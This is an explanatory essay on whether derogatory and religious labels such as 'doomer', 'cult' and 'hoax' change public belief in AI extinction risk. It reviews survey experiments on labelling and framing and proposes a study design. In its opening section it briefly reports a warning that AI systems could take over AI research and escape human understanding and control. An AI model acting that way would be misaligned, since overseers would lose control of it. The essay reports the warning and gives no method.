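# How religious and derogatory labels affect public views of AI risk

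## The labels and the claims they are attached to

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers, executives and campaigners who make this claim usually also ask for safety measures, such as independent testing, incident reporting, legal liability or slower development. Many of their opponents call them "doomers" or a "cult", and call the warning itself "hype", a "hoax" or a rapture story. These labels may change what people believe about AI, or they may only divide people who already disagreed. Most of the evidence on this question is indirect.

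### What the warnings say

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety first issued the best-known warning, a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable systems. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes a mechanism in which AI systems take over AI research, after which capabilities might outrun human understanding and control.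 The signatories wanted the US government to help build the means of slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote more bluntly that the people building AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the probability of extinction above 10 percent, a figure that Hinton called "not unreasonable" on British television, according to Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

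Experts disagree about this, partly because they are answering different questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to humanity as a whole. Yet Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half the respondents in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers gave a probability of 5 percent or more to extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 categories of risk more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe before 2030, but according to Semafor, a catastrophe could mean as little as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These three findings are compatible. "Doomer" can cover someone who holds any of these views, which is one reason for readers who reject the doomers to be careful about which claims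 they are rejecting.

### The names

A label is a word or short phrase, such as "doomer" or "cult", that classifies a claim or the people who make it. Some of the labels are years old. "Doomer" was already common in November 2025, when David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. But Coxon's resignation prompted people to use nearly all the labels in this dispute in print within about five weeks.

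Issues & Insights, an opinion site, replied to Coxon almost at once with *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). On the same day, the historian Nils Gilman published *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), a conversation about "the rapture of the nerds". Three days later the president posted about a hoax, as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traces the idea of a manufactured panic to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. Hamiel, a security blogger, used a psychiatric term in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026). *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) opens with an X post in which a government-linked account used the name of a philosophy as an insult. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) and *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales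 pitch* (Serazio, 2026) target the industry.

| Label | Usual target | What it alleges | Dated example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doomer" | People and groups who warn of AI risk | Irrationality; with "industrial complex" added, a hidden motive | November 2025: Sacks describes a $1 billion plot by wealthy donors, in Roytburg's account |
| "Cult" | People who fear advanced AI, or people who want to build it | Irrationality, sometimes bad character | 11 September 2026: Issues & Insights uses "Doomsday Cult" in a reply to Coxon |
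| "Rapture", "eschatology" | Believers in either an AI paradise or an AI apocalypse | Irrationality: faith in place of evidence | 11 September 2026: Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired*, talks to Gilman |
| "AI psychosis" | Individual researchers who warn | Irrationality | 15 September 2026: Hamiel applies it to Coxon |
| "Effective altruist" | Donors, researchers and companies with ties to that movement | Bad character: an outlook alien to the country | 16 September 2026: the X post that Mathur quotes vows that the United States will "NEVER" be such a country |
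| "Hype", "sales pitch" | Companies that warn about their own products | A hidden motive: advertising | 9 October 2026: Serazio on extinction warnings |
| "Hoax" | The claim that AI could destroy humanity | A hidden motive: political sabotage | 14 September 2026: Trump's posts, as ABC News reported them |
| "Psyop" | The public alarm of September 2026 | A hidden motive: coordinated manipulation | September 2026: Sacks and his podcast co-hosts, in Basu's account |

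The hidden motives alleged in the table contradict one another. Serazio argues that the warnings help the companies, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. Trump argued from the opposite premise, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Both charges can lower trust in the same chief executives, but a listener who accepts both would have to reconcile them.

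### Frames, claims, people and comparisons

A label is narrower than a frame, which is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. Someone who writes about AI and children but leaves out extinction has chosen a frame, and readers may never notice the choice. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that the themes of jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least. This result concerns subject matter and doesn't show how people would have responded if the extinction message had come with a derogatory remark about the people who deliver it.

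According to Scientific American, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to answer the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He was using a label to object to a frame, in this case the wording of the questions.

Labels on claims also differ in logic from labels on people. If AI could destroy humanity, "hoax" is wrong, but "cult" could still be accurate, because a group can be closed, credulous and devoted to its leaders and still be right about AI. A label on people bears on their claim only through source discrediting, which means lowering trust in a claim by attacking the motives, competence or character of whoever makes it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, part of which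 prioritizes preventing catastrophes), told Roytburg that some wealthy people's belief that the risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right about the logic. But most people cannot check the technical case for AI risk and have to rely on testimony. For them, the motives of whoever is testifying are relevant evidence, so not every effect of such a label is a failure of reasoning.

A religious comparison may be an insult or analysis, and readers cannot tell which from the vocabulary alone. Gilman supports his comparison with the political philosopher Eric Voegelin's idea that modern movements try to bring the final judgment of history into the present world. He finds the same pattern in Silicon Valley, where a small circle of initiates expects a technical process to deliver either abundance or extinction soon. Kelly adds that the predictions allow no outcome between heaven on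 earth and death for everyone. Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, points to an early text in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the most prominent people warning about AI, described the pursuit of superintelligence as "the Interim Meaning of Life". Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, uses "eschatology", the theological term for doctrines of the last things, to describe what tech leaders believe about the future.

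Comparisons like these are open to dispute. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, which fits poorly with Kelly's heaven-or-extinction description. The Issues & Insights editorial lists forecasts of disaster that did not come true, including Paul Ehrlich's on famine and Jimmy Carter's on oil, and concludes that Coxon's deserves little attention. That argument is about the track record of predictions, and the word "cult" makes it neither stronger nor weaker. Audiences may still hear an insult even when the writer defends the comparison.

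"Cult" is the hardest of these words to study, because writers use it in support of opposite policies. Maréchal applies it to billionaires who believe in superintelligence and are spending heavily to create it, and urges readers to start pushing back. The Issues & Insights editorial applies it to people who fear the same technology, and implies that work on it should carry on. Readers who believe Maréchal will probably want more control over AI companies, while those who believe the editorial will probably want less. The two groups also overlap, since Maréchal counts effective altruism among the ideologies of the people building AI, while the Trump administration casts effective altruists as the enemy of AI progress, as Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. Answers to a survey question about "the AI cult" would be impossible to interpret unless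 the question said who belonged to it.

### How researchers could measure an effect

The standard tool is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different texts. Randomization should make the groups about equal in age, share of Republicans and prior worry, so the texts are the most likely cause of any clear difference in their answers. The average effect of a text is the mean difference in an outcome between people who saw it and people who did not.

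Suppose 1,000 people read the same warning from an AI researcher, and for 500 of them the text adds that critics call the researcher's circle a doomsday cult. Everyone then rates the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0 to 100. If the mean is 40 without the label and 37 with it, the label's average effect is minus 3 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible, the margin of error on the difference is also about 3 points, so the effect would be barely distinguishable from zero. Four times as many respondents would halve the margin. The average may also differ from every reader's reaction. If half the readers lower their ratings by 10 points and the other half, annoyed by the insult, raise theirs by 4, the average effect is still minus 3, although the label has mostly divided readers.

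Surveys without random assignment support weaker conclusions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a science book talk at Harvard before and after the event on 11 March 2026. This design can record a change in the audience's opinions, but it has no comparison group that missed the talk, and people who attend a book talk on AI risk are unlikely to resemble the public. The effects of political events are even harder to interpret. Trump's posts about a hoax appeared two days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, and within about a week of Coxon's resignation. For many Americans, a post from a president is also a cue, a signal from a trusted or disliked figure that people use to form an opinion, whatever words he uses. Changes in the polls that month therefore could not separate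 the effect of the word "hoax" from the effects of Trump himself and the other news.

### Four things a label might change

An experimenter also has to decide what to ask participants after they see a label. Public argument about these labels tends not to distinguish between four outcomes. Belief in AI risk is how likely or serious a person thinks the catastrophe is. Support for safety measures is a policy preference. Trust in the people warning is a judgment about sources, and willingness to act covers conduct such as signing, donating, voting on the issue or speaking up at work.

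People can change their beliefs about AI without changing which policies they support. In March 2024, researchers at the University of California, Merced randomly assigned American adults to read short texts about AI and jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read about the rapid development of language models predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed. The study was about employment, not extinction, so it shows only that such a gap between belief and policy support is possible.

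People can also support AI safety measures without believing the warnings about extinction. The Inquirer noted that surveys already find most Americans favour government rules for AI, and someone may want independent testing because of fraud or job losses while thinking the extinction story absurd. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, is sceptical of the extinction scenarios and separates "AI safety" from "AI doom". If many people draw the same distinction, ridicule could completely discredit doomers and still do little to reduce support for safety measures.

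Trust can also change separately from the other responses, though less obviously. Ball argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. A reader who agrees will trust Amodei less and perhaps fear extinction less, but may well conclude that companies with so much influence over public debate need closer supervision. Action is probably the least connected to belief, since a person can accept every part of a warning and still not want to be seen with the people who issue it. An experiment that measured only belief would not detect that reluctance.

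No published experiment seems to have randomly attached "cult" or "doomer" to an AI risk warning and measured any of these four outcomes. The Harvard survey reports comparatively little earlier work even on the simpler question of how audiences revise their views when they hear the arguments for AI risk. The nearest experiments vary the story without naming the people who tell it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, for example, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants on whether doomsday accounts draw attention away from present problems such as bias. The direct evidence about AI is therefore mostly about frames, while experiments on derogatory labels come from other fields and apply to AI only by analogy.

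## Changing beliefs or dividing audiences

When a critic calls the people who warn of AI risk a "cult", five things could happen. The word could lower belief in the risk throughout the audience (a belief shift). It could push groups apart without a general change of belief in one direction (sorting), for instance if Republicans trust the critic and come to doubt the warning while Democrats dislike the critic and come to take the warning more seriously. It could change who pays attention, because some people won't read what they take to be a cult's literature and others will read it out of curiosity. It could make people reluctant to be seen with the labelled group, even if they share its view. Or it could have no effect, because the people who use the word and enjoy hearing it already disbelieved the warning.

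Several of these could happen at once. A label might lower belief in the warning by a point or two in both parties and also deter many of the believers who would have signed a petition. But each effect would produce a different pattern in the data, and most of the usual measurements would miss at least one of them.

| Possible effect | What the data would look like | What would hide or distort it |
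|---|---|---|
| Belief shift | People who see the label rate the risk lower than people who don't, in every party | Too few respondents |
| Sorting | Ratings fall in one party and rise in the other | Reporting only the average effect |
| Change of attention | Different people choose to read about AI risk, whatever happens to the opinions of those who do | Making every respondent read the text |
| Affiliation cost | Private ratings stay the same, but fewer people sign, donate or speak under their own names | Asking only anonymous questions about belief |
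| No effect | Random exposure to the label changes nothing, although people who use it disbelieve far more often than people who don't | Surveys without random assignment |

### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In each party, 60 percent think AI risk is serious, and half of those people, or 30 percent of the party, would sign a public petition for safety measures. An experimenter shows some people a warning and others the same warning with the word "cult" attached.

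| Result | Democrats who think the risk is serious | Republicans who think so | Average | Would sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning without the label | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Label causes a belief shift | 56% | 56% | 56% | 28% |
| Label causes sorting | 64% | 56% | 60% | 30% |
| Label imposes an affiliation cost | 60% | 60% | 60% | 22% |

In the sorting case, the average effect on belief is zero, but the parties now differ by 8 points on a question where they used to agree. Splitting the answers by party would reveal this change, but it wouldn't help in the affiliation case, because nobody's belief has changed even though the petition has lost more than a quarter of its signatures.

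A label that doesn't change anyone's beliefs can still look very powerful in an ordinary poll. Suppose 40 percent of people dismiss AI risk and the rest take it seriously, and that the word "doomer" is used by half of the first group and 5 percent of the second. Then 87 percent of the people who use the word would dismiss the risk, compared with 26 percent of those who don't, even if the word had never changed anyone's mind. A widening gap between liberals and conservatives in the polls would be just as hard to interpret.

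### What the phrase "conspiracy theory" does

People use "conspiracy theory" much as they use "doomer", to classify a claim as the kind irrational people believe. Philosophers and political scientists have long assumed that the phrase discredits the claims it is applied to. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, Wood (2016) found that nobody had tested this assumption and ran two experiments to test it.

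In Wood's first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely twenty claims were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen claims were speculative, such as the claim that the government secretly permits terrorism on its own soil. Five described things that had happened, such as the government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens. The questions called every item a "conspiracy theory" for 67 participants and an "idea" for the other 83. The speculative claims averaged 2.46 in both groups. The true claims averaged 3.34 when labeled conspiracy theories and 3.23 when labeled ideas, a difference that could easily be due to chance and was in the opposite direction from what Wood had predicted.

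Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment because most people already have some opinion about government cover-ups. In a mock news article, Canada's ruling Conservatives denied having spent public money on their re-election campaign. The headline referred to "Conspiracy Theories" for half of the 802 American participants and to "Corruption Allegations" for the rest, and the article was otherwise identical. Participants rated the accusations from 1 to 7 on qualities such as plausibility. The average was 4.81 with the conspiracy label and 4.89 without it. The statistical interval for the label's effect ran from a decrease of 0.23 points to an increase of 0.07. The label was no more effective on people who generally reject conspiracy theories, although Wood had expected it to be.

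This is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. Wood chose the sample size to detect a fall of a fifth of a standard deviation, which on a yes-or-no question would be roughly a fall from 50 to 40 percent. The difference Wood measured was 0.07 standard deviations, which would be 3 or 4 percentage points on the same question. A campaigner would care a lot about a difference of that size, but Wood's experiment could not distinguish it from zero.

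A later experiment on 1,000 American adults did find lower belief. Each person rated one of three statements about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Belief that Lee Harvey Oswald had help averaged 6.25 out of 10 when the statement was plain, 6.22 when it defended the "conspiracy theory" as justified, and 4.78 when it called the idea an "unjustified belief" and "just another conspiracy theory". The experiment doesn't show whether the phrase "just another conspiracy theory" caused the drop, because the dismissive statement differed in other ways. "Unjustified" is an assertion about the evidence as well as an insult. The statement also reversed the question, so that agreeing with it counted as disbelief in a conspiracy. Some survey respondents tend to agree with any statement, and that habit alone would have raised the score on the plain version and lowered it on the dismissive one. The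 result is still a reason to test stronger wording than Wood's, because "doomsday cult" is closer to "just another conspiracy theory" than to a neutral headline.

### Disbelief may come first

Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, considered the reverse explanation, that people choose the label because they already disbelieve the claim. They first repeated Wood's first experiment with 170 Americans and a longer list of questions, including whether other people would ridicule a believer. Only one of fourteen comparisons reached statistical significance, about what chance would produce. That one result disappeared when they excluded the 43 people who misremembered what the survey had called the statements. All but one of the 43 had seen the word "idea" but remembered "conspiracy theory". Many readers seem to supply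 the label themselves, so printing it may add little.

However, nearly all the people dropped came from one of the experiment's two groups, so the groups that remained may no longer have been comparable. With 170 participants, the study could also reliably detect only an effect more than twice as large as the one Wood had aimed to detect.

The other three studies looked at who uses the label. Among 199 students at a British university, those who agreed less with a statement were more inclined to call it a conspiracy theory, but the correlations were weak, at −0.17 for general statements and −0.22 for specific ones. Douglas and colleagues then varied how believable the statements were. They asked 150 Americans about pairs of claims, such as a US government plot behind the September 11 attacks and one behind the 2004 Asian tsunami. Another 151 Americans saw either the more or the less plausible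 version of four claims. For example, some read that North Korea had hijacked the missing Malaysian airliner, and others read that a black hole had consumed it. In both of these studies, people more readily called the less plausible claims "conspiracy theories" and those who believed them "conspiracy theorists".

Douglas and colleagues conclude that disbelief affects the use of the label more than the label affects disbelief. Their evidence that disbelief leads to labelling is fairly convincing, although the tsunami plot and the black hole differ from the items they were paired with in more than plausibility. The comparison between the two directions is less convincing. A black hole pushes people towards disbelief much more strongly than one word in a survey instruction could, so it isn't surprising that it produced the bigger response. They also note that "fake news", another label that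 sceptics favour, does seem to have an immediate effect on judgments of truth. The effects of labels may therefore differ, and nobody knows whether "doomer" works more like "fake news" or like the label they studied.

Partisanship could also explain why people choose a label. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Louis-Sidois, 2026) describes a French experiment to test whether people call a claim a conspiracy theory because they dislike its source or because they find it implausible. Respondents would read a claim, such as that the authorities are covertly preparing for civil war, attributed to the left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon, to the far-right politician Éric Zemmour or to nobody. If people call the same claim a conspiracy theory more often when it comes from a politician they dislike, but rate it no less plausible, then they are using the label to express hostility to the source. Louis-Sidois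 completed the plan on 30 July 2026, before collecting any data. The experiment could easily be adapted to AI by attributing the same warning to executives, to academics or to politicians of either party.

None of these experiments measured whether labels make people reluctant to associate with a group. Wood suggested that the phrase might damage the reputation of conspiracy theorists but not of their theories, and that people who answer anonymously have no need to avoid looking like conspiracy theorists. A study described by Douglas and colleagues offers some evidence that people fear the social consequences. Lantian and colleagues asked French internet users to write a text supporting or criticizing conspiracy theories about the 2015 shooting at *Charlie Hebdo*, and those who wrote in support were more afraid of social exclusion. But the instructions called the claims "conspiracy theories"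 in both groups, so the fear may come from defending an unpopular view rather than from the label. Damage to people's reputations matters more for AI than it did for Wood's scandal, because "doomer" and "cult" are names for people.

### Whether opposing groups move together

The possibility that labels sort audiences depends on a long-running debate in political psychology. According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people want to reach particular conclusions as well as correct ones, and they interpret new information to fit the conclusions they want. In the theory's strongest version, an unwelcome argument backfires and makes people more certain of what they already thought. Coppock, a political scientist, traces this idea to a 1956 book about a doomsday cult by Festinger, Riecken and Schachter. Festinger and his colleagues expected the cult's members to believe more firmly after the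 predicted disaster failed to arrive.

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that the same facts or arguments almost always move different groups in the same direction and by about the same amount, so groups that start far apart stay far apart. The movement is usually small, about 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. That is slightly more than the difference Wood measured, but well within Wood's interval. The experiments on "conspiracy theory" therefore don't show that the phrase is less persuasive than an ordinary newspaper column.

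One of Coppock's experiments used such a column. With Emily Ekins and David Kirby, he randomly gave some people an op-ed in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax. Everyone then rated the policy from 1 to 7. Among 860 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the column raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, including congressional staff and journalists, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock found no backlash, where an argument pushes people further from its position, in any of the experiments he ran or reanalysed. He cites Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and also found none.

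Two groups can move in the same direction and still end up further apart. On Mechanical Turk, Republicans, who already liked the flat tax more, shifted about twice as far as Democrats, so the column widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points. Coppock counts this as parallel movement because both groups moved towards the argument and the differences in size are mild. For someone who wants to know whether labels divide the public, it would count as a belief shift that also added some division. In a discussion of the book, published as *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist John Sides similarly asked whether a message that moves Democrats two or three times as far as Republicans really supports the theory.

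Coppock's claim applies to labels only if they count as persuasive information, meaning facts and arguments that aim to move an attitude in a particular direction. He excludes group cues, which he accepts can move people in opposite directions. For example, news that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less.

Calling a group a "doomsday cult" makes a claim about how its members think, which is an argument of a sort, and also shows the listener who holds the group in contempt. The contempt should matter more when the listener knows and cares who is speaking. If that's right, the label would slightly reduce belief in AI risk across both parties when it comes from unnamed critics, but split opinion along party lines when it comes from a president. Coppock's evidence supports the first prediction only to the extent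 that a label works like an argument, and his book doesn't address the second.

In a 2019 draft of his book, Coppock uses an invented example to show that one message can have several effects. A progressive listens to her uncle argue for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. Her support for the wall drops from 2 to 1 out of 100, because she now associates it with bigotry. Her support for other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25, because some of his points about security were new to her. Her liking for him falls from 90 to 8. Someone who asked her only about the uncle would conclude that he had persuaded her of nothing. The same mistake is possible with insulting labels, because a listener can resent a critic for saying "cult" and still become a little less worried about AI.

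The other scholars in *Conversation Among Critics* mostly accepted that backlash is rare but questioned how much follows from that. Eunji Kim argued that most political messages now come with group cues, which puts them outside the book's claim. Jamie Druckman pointed out that Coppock never measured or manipulated people's motives, so the absence of backlash doesn't show that motivated reasoning is absent. Andrew Little thought motivated reasoning would usually weaken the effect of information without reversing it. He also noted that partisans who see different information can grow further apart in their views even if they would respond to the same information in the same way. This last point is the most difficult for studies of labels, because conservatives and liberals probably don't hear "doomer" equally often or from the same people, and an experiment that shows everyone the same sentence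 deliberately removes that difference.

### Replies and the passage of time

Outside a laboratory, people also hear replies to a label. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, studied how frames work when opponents offer their own, using disputes about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not eliminate it, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it. If labels behave in the same way, repeating "doomer" would have less effect than a critic might hope, and a good reply from people who warn about AI risk would undo some of the damage. Experiments that present a label without a reply may therefore overstate its effect.

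Timing also matters. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) complained that most framing research covers a single moment, while campaigns last for months. They describe later experiments in which Chong and Druckman spread the competing messages over time. Earlier arguments became harder to recall, and people tended to give more weight to later ones, although this depended on how they processed information. If labels work the same way, a label would have most of its influence just after someone uses it, and the next strong message would displace it.

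Coppock found that between a third and a half of a persuasive effect typically remained after ten days. The flat-tax column kept 80 percent of its effect among Republicans on Mechanical Turk and 58 percent among Democrats there, but less than half among the policy professionals. In the one study with a thirty-day follow-up, the effect had not shrunk further since day ten. An insult's effect might fade faster than an argument's, since an insult gives people less to remember, or more slowly, since a vivid word is easy to repeat. There seems to be no evidence either way.

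### How many people a good test needs

Detecting effects this small requires large samples. The number of people needed in each arm (a group that receives the same text) is usually approximated as 7.85 times the sum of the two arms' variances, divided by the square of the effect. The 7.85 assumes the conventional 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and 80 percent chance, known as the power, of detecting a real effect. When about half of the people in each arm answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance in each arm is about 0.25. Detecting a fall from 50 to 47 percent therefore takes 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03², or about 4,360 people per arm, compared with about 400 in Wood's larger experiment.

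To detect sorting of 3 points, meaning a 3-point difference between a label's effect on Democrats and its effect on Republicans, researchers need about four times as many people as they need to detect a 3-point overall effect, or 17,440 per arm if the parties are equal in size. Each party supplies only half of an arm, which doubles the variance of each party's estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. Published experiments of ordinary size that report "no difference between the parties" therefore provide almost no evidence against mild sorting.

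Larger effects can be detected with much smaller samples. In the invented example above, sorting produced an 8-point difference between the parties, which would take about 2,450 people per arm to detect. Detecting the fall in signatures from 30 to 22 percent would take only about 470 per arm. If labels reduce people's willingness to affiliate publicly by anywhere near that much, a fairly modest experiment would show it. The main obstacle has been that researchers ask people what they think rather than what they would put their names to.

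Asking people for their views before the experiment also reduces the sample needed, because researchers can then subtract much of the variation unrelated to the label. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, the required sample falls from 4,360 per arm to about 2,220.

### A design that would separate the possibilities

A good study would first survey respondents a week or two before they read any labels, asking for their party, how they rate AI risk and whether they use words like "doomer" themselves. The delay would make it harder for people to remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent. The first survey would also let researchers look for divisions other than party, since people who already feel uneasy about technology companies may react differently from people who admire them.

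Researchers would then randomly give each person one of five texts, all containing the same warning from the same AI researcher. The first contains only the warning. The second adds that critics disagree with "the AI safety community", a neutral label, and the third adds that critics disagree with "the AI doomsday cult". The fourth adds a counterargument from the critics with no label, for example that earlier forecasts of disaster did not come true. The fifth combines this counterargument with the "cult" label.

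Comparing the "cult" text with the neutral text isolates the effect of the insult. If researchers compared it only with the bare warning, a fall in belief could come from learning that critics exist. The plain counterargument helps researchers judge the size of the label's effect. If a sentence of ordinary argument lowers belief by five points, a label that lowers it by one is comparatively weak. The combined text would show whether adding an insult makes an argument more or less persuasive.

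To distinguish persuasion from partisan cues, researchers could attribute the criticism to unnamed experts for some respondents and to a well-known Republican or Democrat for others. If a label lowered belief in AI risk among supporters of both parties when it came from unnamed experts, but divided them when it came from a politician, it would be working mainly as a partisan cue. This design multiplies the number of respondent groups, and a team that can't fund them all should probably keep the neutral label and drop the combined text.

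The questions afterwards would cover belief, support for specific safety measures and trust in the researcher who gave the warning. To test whether the label makes people reluctant to be associated with the group, the survey would also invite respondents to sign a real petition and tell a random half that the organizers will publish their names. If "cult" reduces public signatures but not private ones, people are avoiding association with the group rather than rejecting its cause. A list experiment would help check the answers about belief. Some respondents would see a list of unrelated statements, and others would see the same list with "AI could cause human extinction" added. Everyone would report only how many statements they accept, so nobody would have to admit to accepting any particular one. To measure attention, the survey could offer a choice of articles, including one by the labelled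 group, and record which ones people open.

If "cult" makes no difference to any of these answers, in a sample large enough to rule out an effect of 3 points, the first survey could still help explain how the label relates to belief. If respondents who said in that survey that they use such words also rated the risk much lower than others did, the result would fit the explanation from Douglas and colleagues that people disbelieve first and apply the label afterward.

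Finally, the researchers would need to survey everyone again three or four weeks later, ideally after showing a random half of the respondents a reply from the people who warn about AI risk. This follow-up is the expensive part. If half of a 3-point effect survives, detecting the remaining 1.5 points takes about 17,440 people per arm, or about 8,900 if the analysis also uses answers from the first survey, and some respondents will have dropped out by then. A team that could afford only two arms of that size would still learn more by comparing a neutral label with a derogatory one and following up a month later than by testing five arms in a single survey.

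## Experiments on how AI risk is described

In the closest existing experiments on AI, researchers varied the warning but not what they called the people giving it. The results show how easily opinions about AI shift, which gives a rough idea of how much a label could change them.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics often object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week after the editorial, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the warnings "sound closer to a religion than research" and drew attention away from other catastrophes. Critics often make the religious comparison and the charge of distraction together,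 although either could be true without the other.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. In each of three experiments, they randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. The experiments took place between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited all participants through Prolific,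 a website that pays people to take part in studies.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the increase was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. That increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing (they had registered 69 in advance).

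For the capability question, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. This wording combines what AI could do with what it will do, so someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but won't has no obvious way to answer. The researchers noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. But their most consistent result still comes from the capability question.

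If talk of extinction distracts people, the extinction headlines should have reduced concern about present harms. The only result in that direction came from the second experiment, where people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Calculated from the published P value, the plausible range for that estimate is about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes the second experiment's −0.42. On the questions about capability and likelihood, the estimates for present harms were all positive, though only the first experiment's increase of 0.18 points on the five-point capability scale remained significant after the correction.

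This is fairly strong evidence that extinction warnings don't make individuals worry less about bias or job losses. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones. The complaint in the *Nature* editorial, however, was about public discussion and action. Long-term risks could displace present ones there even if individuals worry about both, because front-page space and legislative time are limited. Testing this complaint would require data on news coverage and legislative agendas.

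All these ratings also call for some caution. Respondents thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Few people can really believe that biased software would matter as much as a catastrophe for all of humanity, so some of the answers probably express a general attitude to AI rather than a considered estimate.

### Longer and shorter texts

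Longer texts can have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment published in *Science Communication* (2025), some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's dangers, others read a matching article on its benefits, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The article on dangers lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. Among those who read about the dangers, support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points, but support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21.

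The dangers in that article were mostly ones such as serious errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write, so the experiment is better evidence about everyday harms than about extinction. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 877 and 829 in the other two. If impatient people feel differently about AI, removing them from only two of the groups would distort the comparison, although probably not by enough to produce an effect of 0.80.

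A single sentence about AI's dangers had a much smaller effect in an earlier survey experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Among people who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", 55 percent supported developing it, compared with 59 percent of those who read a hopeful sentence and 58 percent of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

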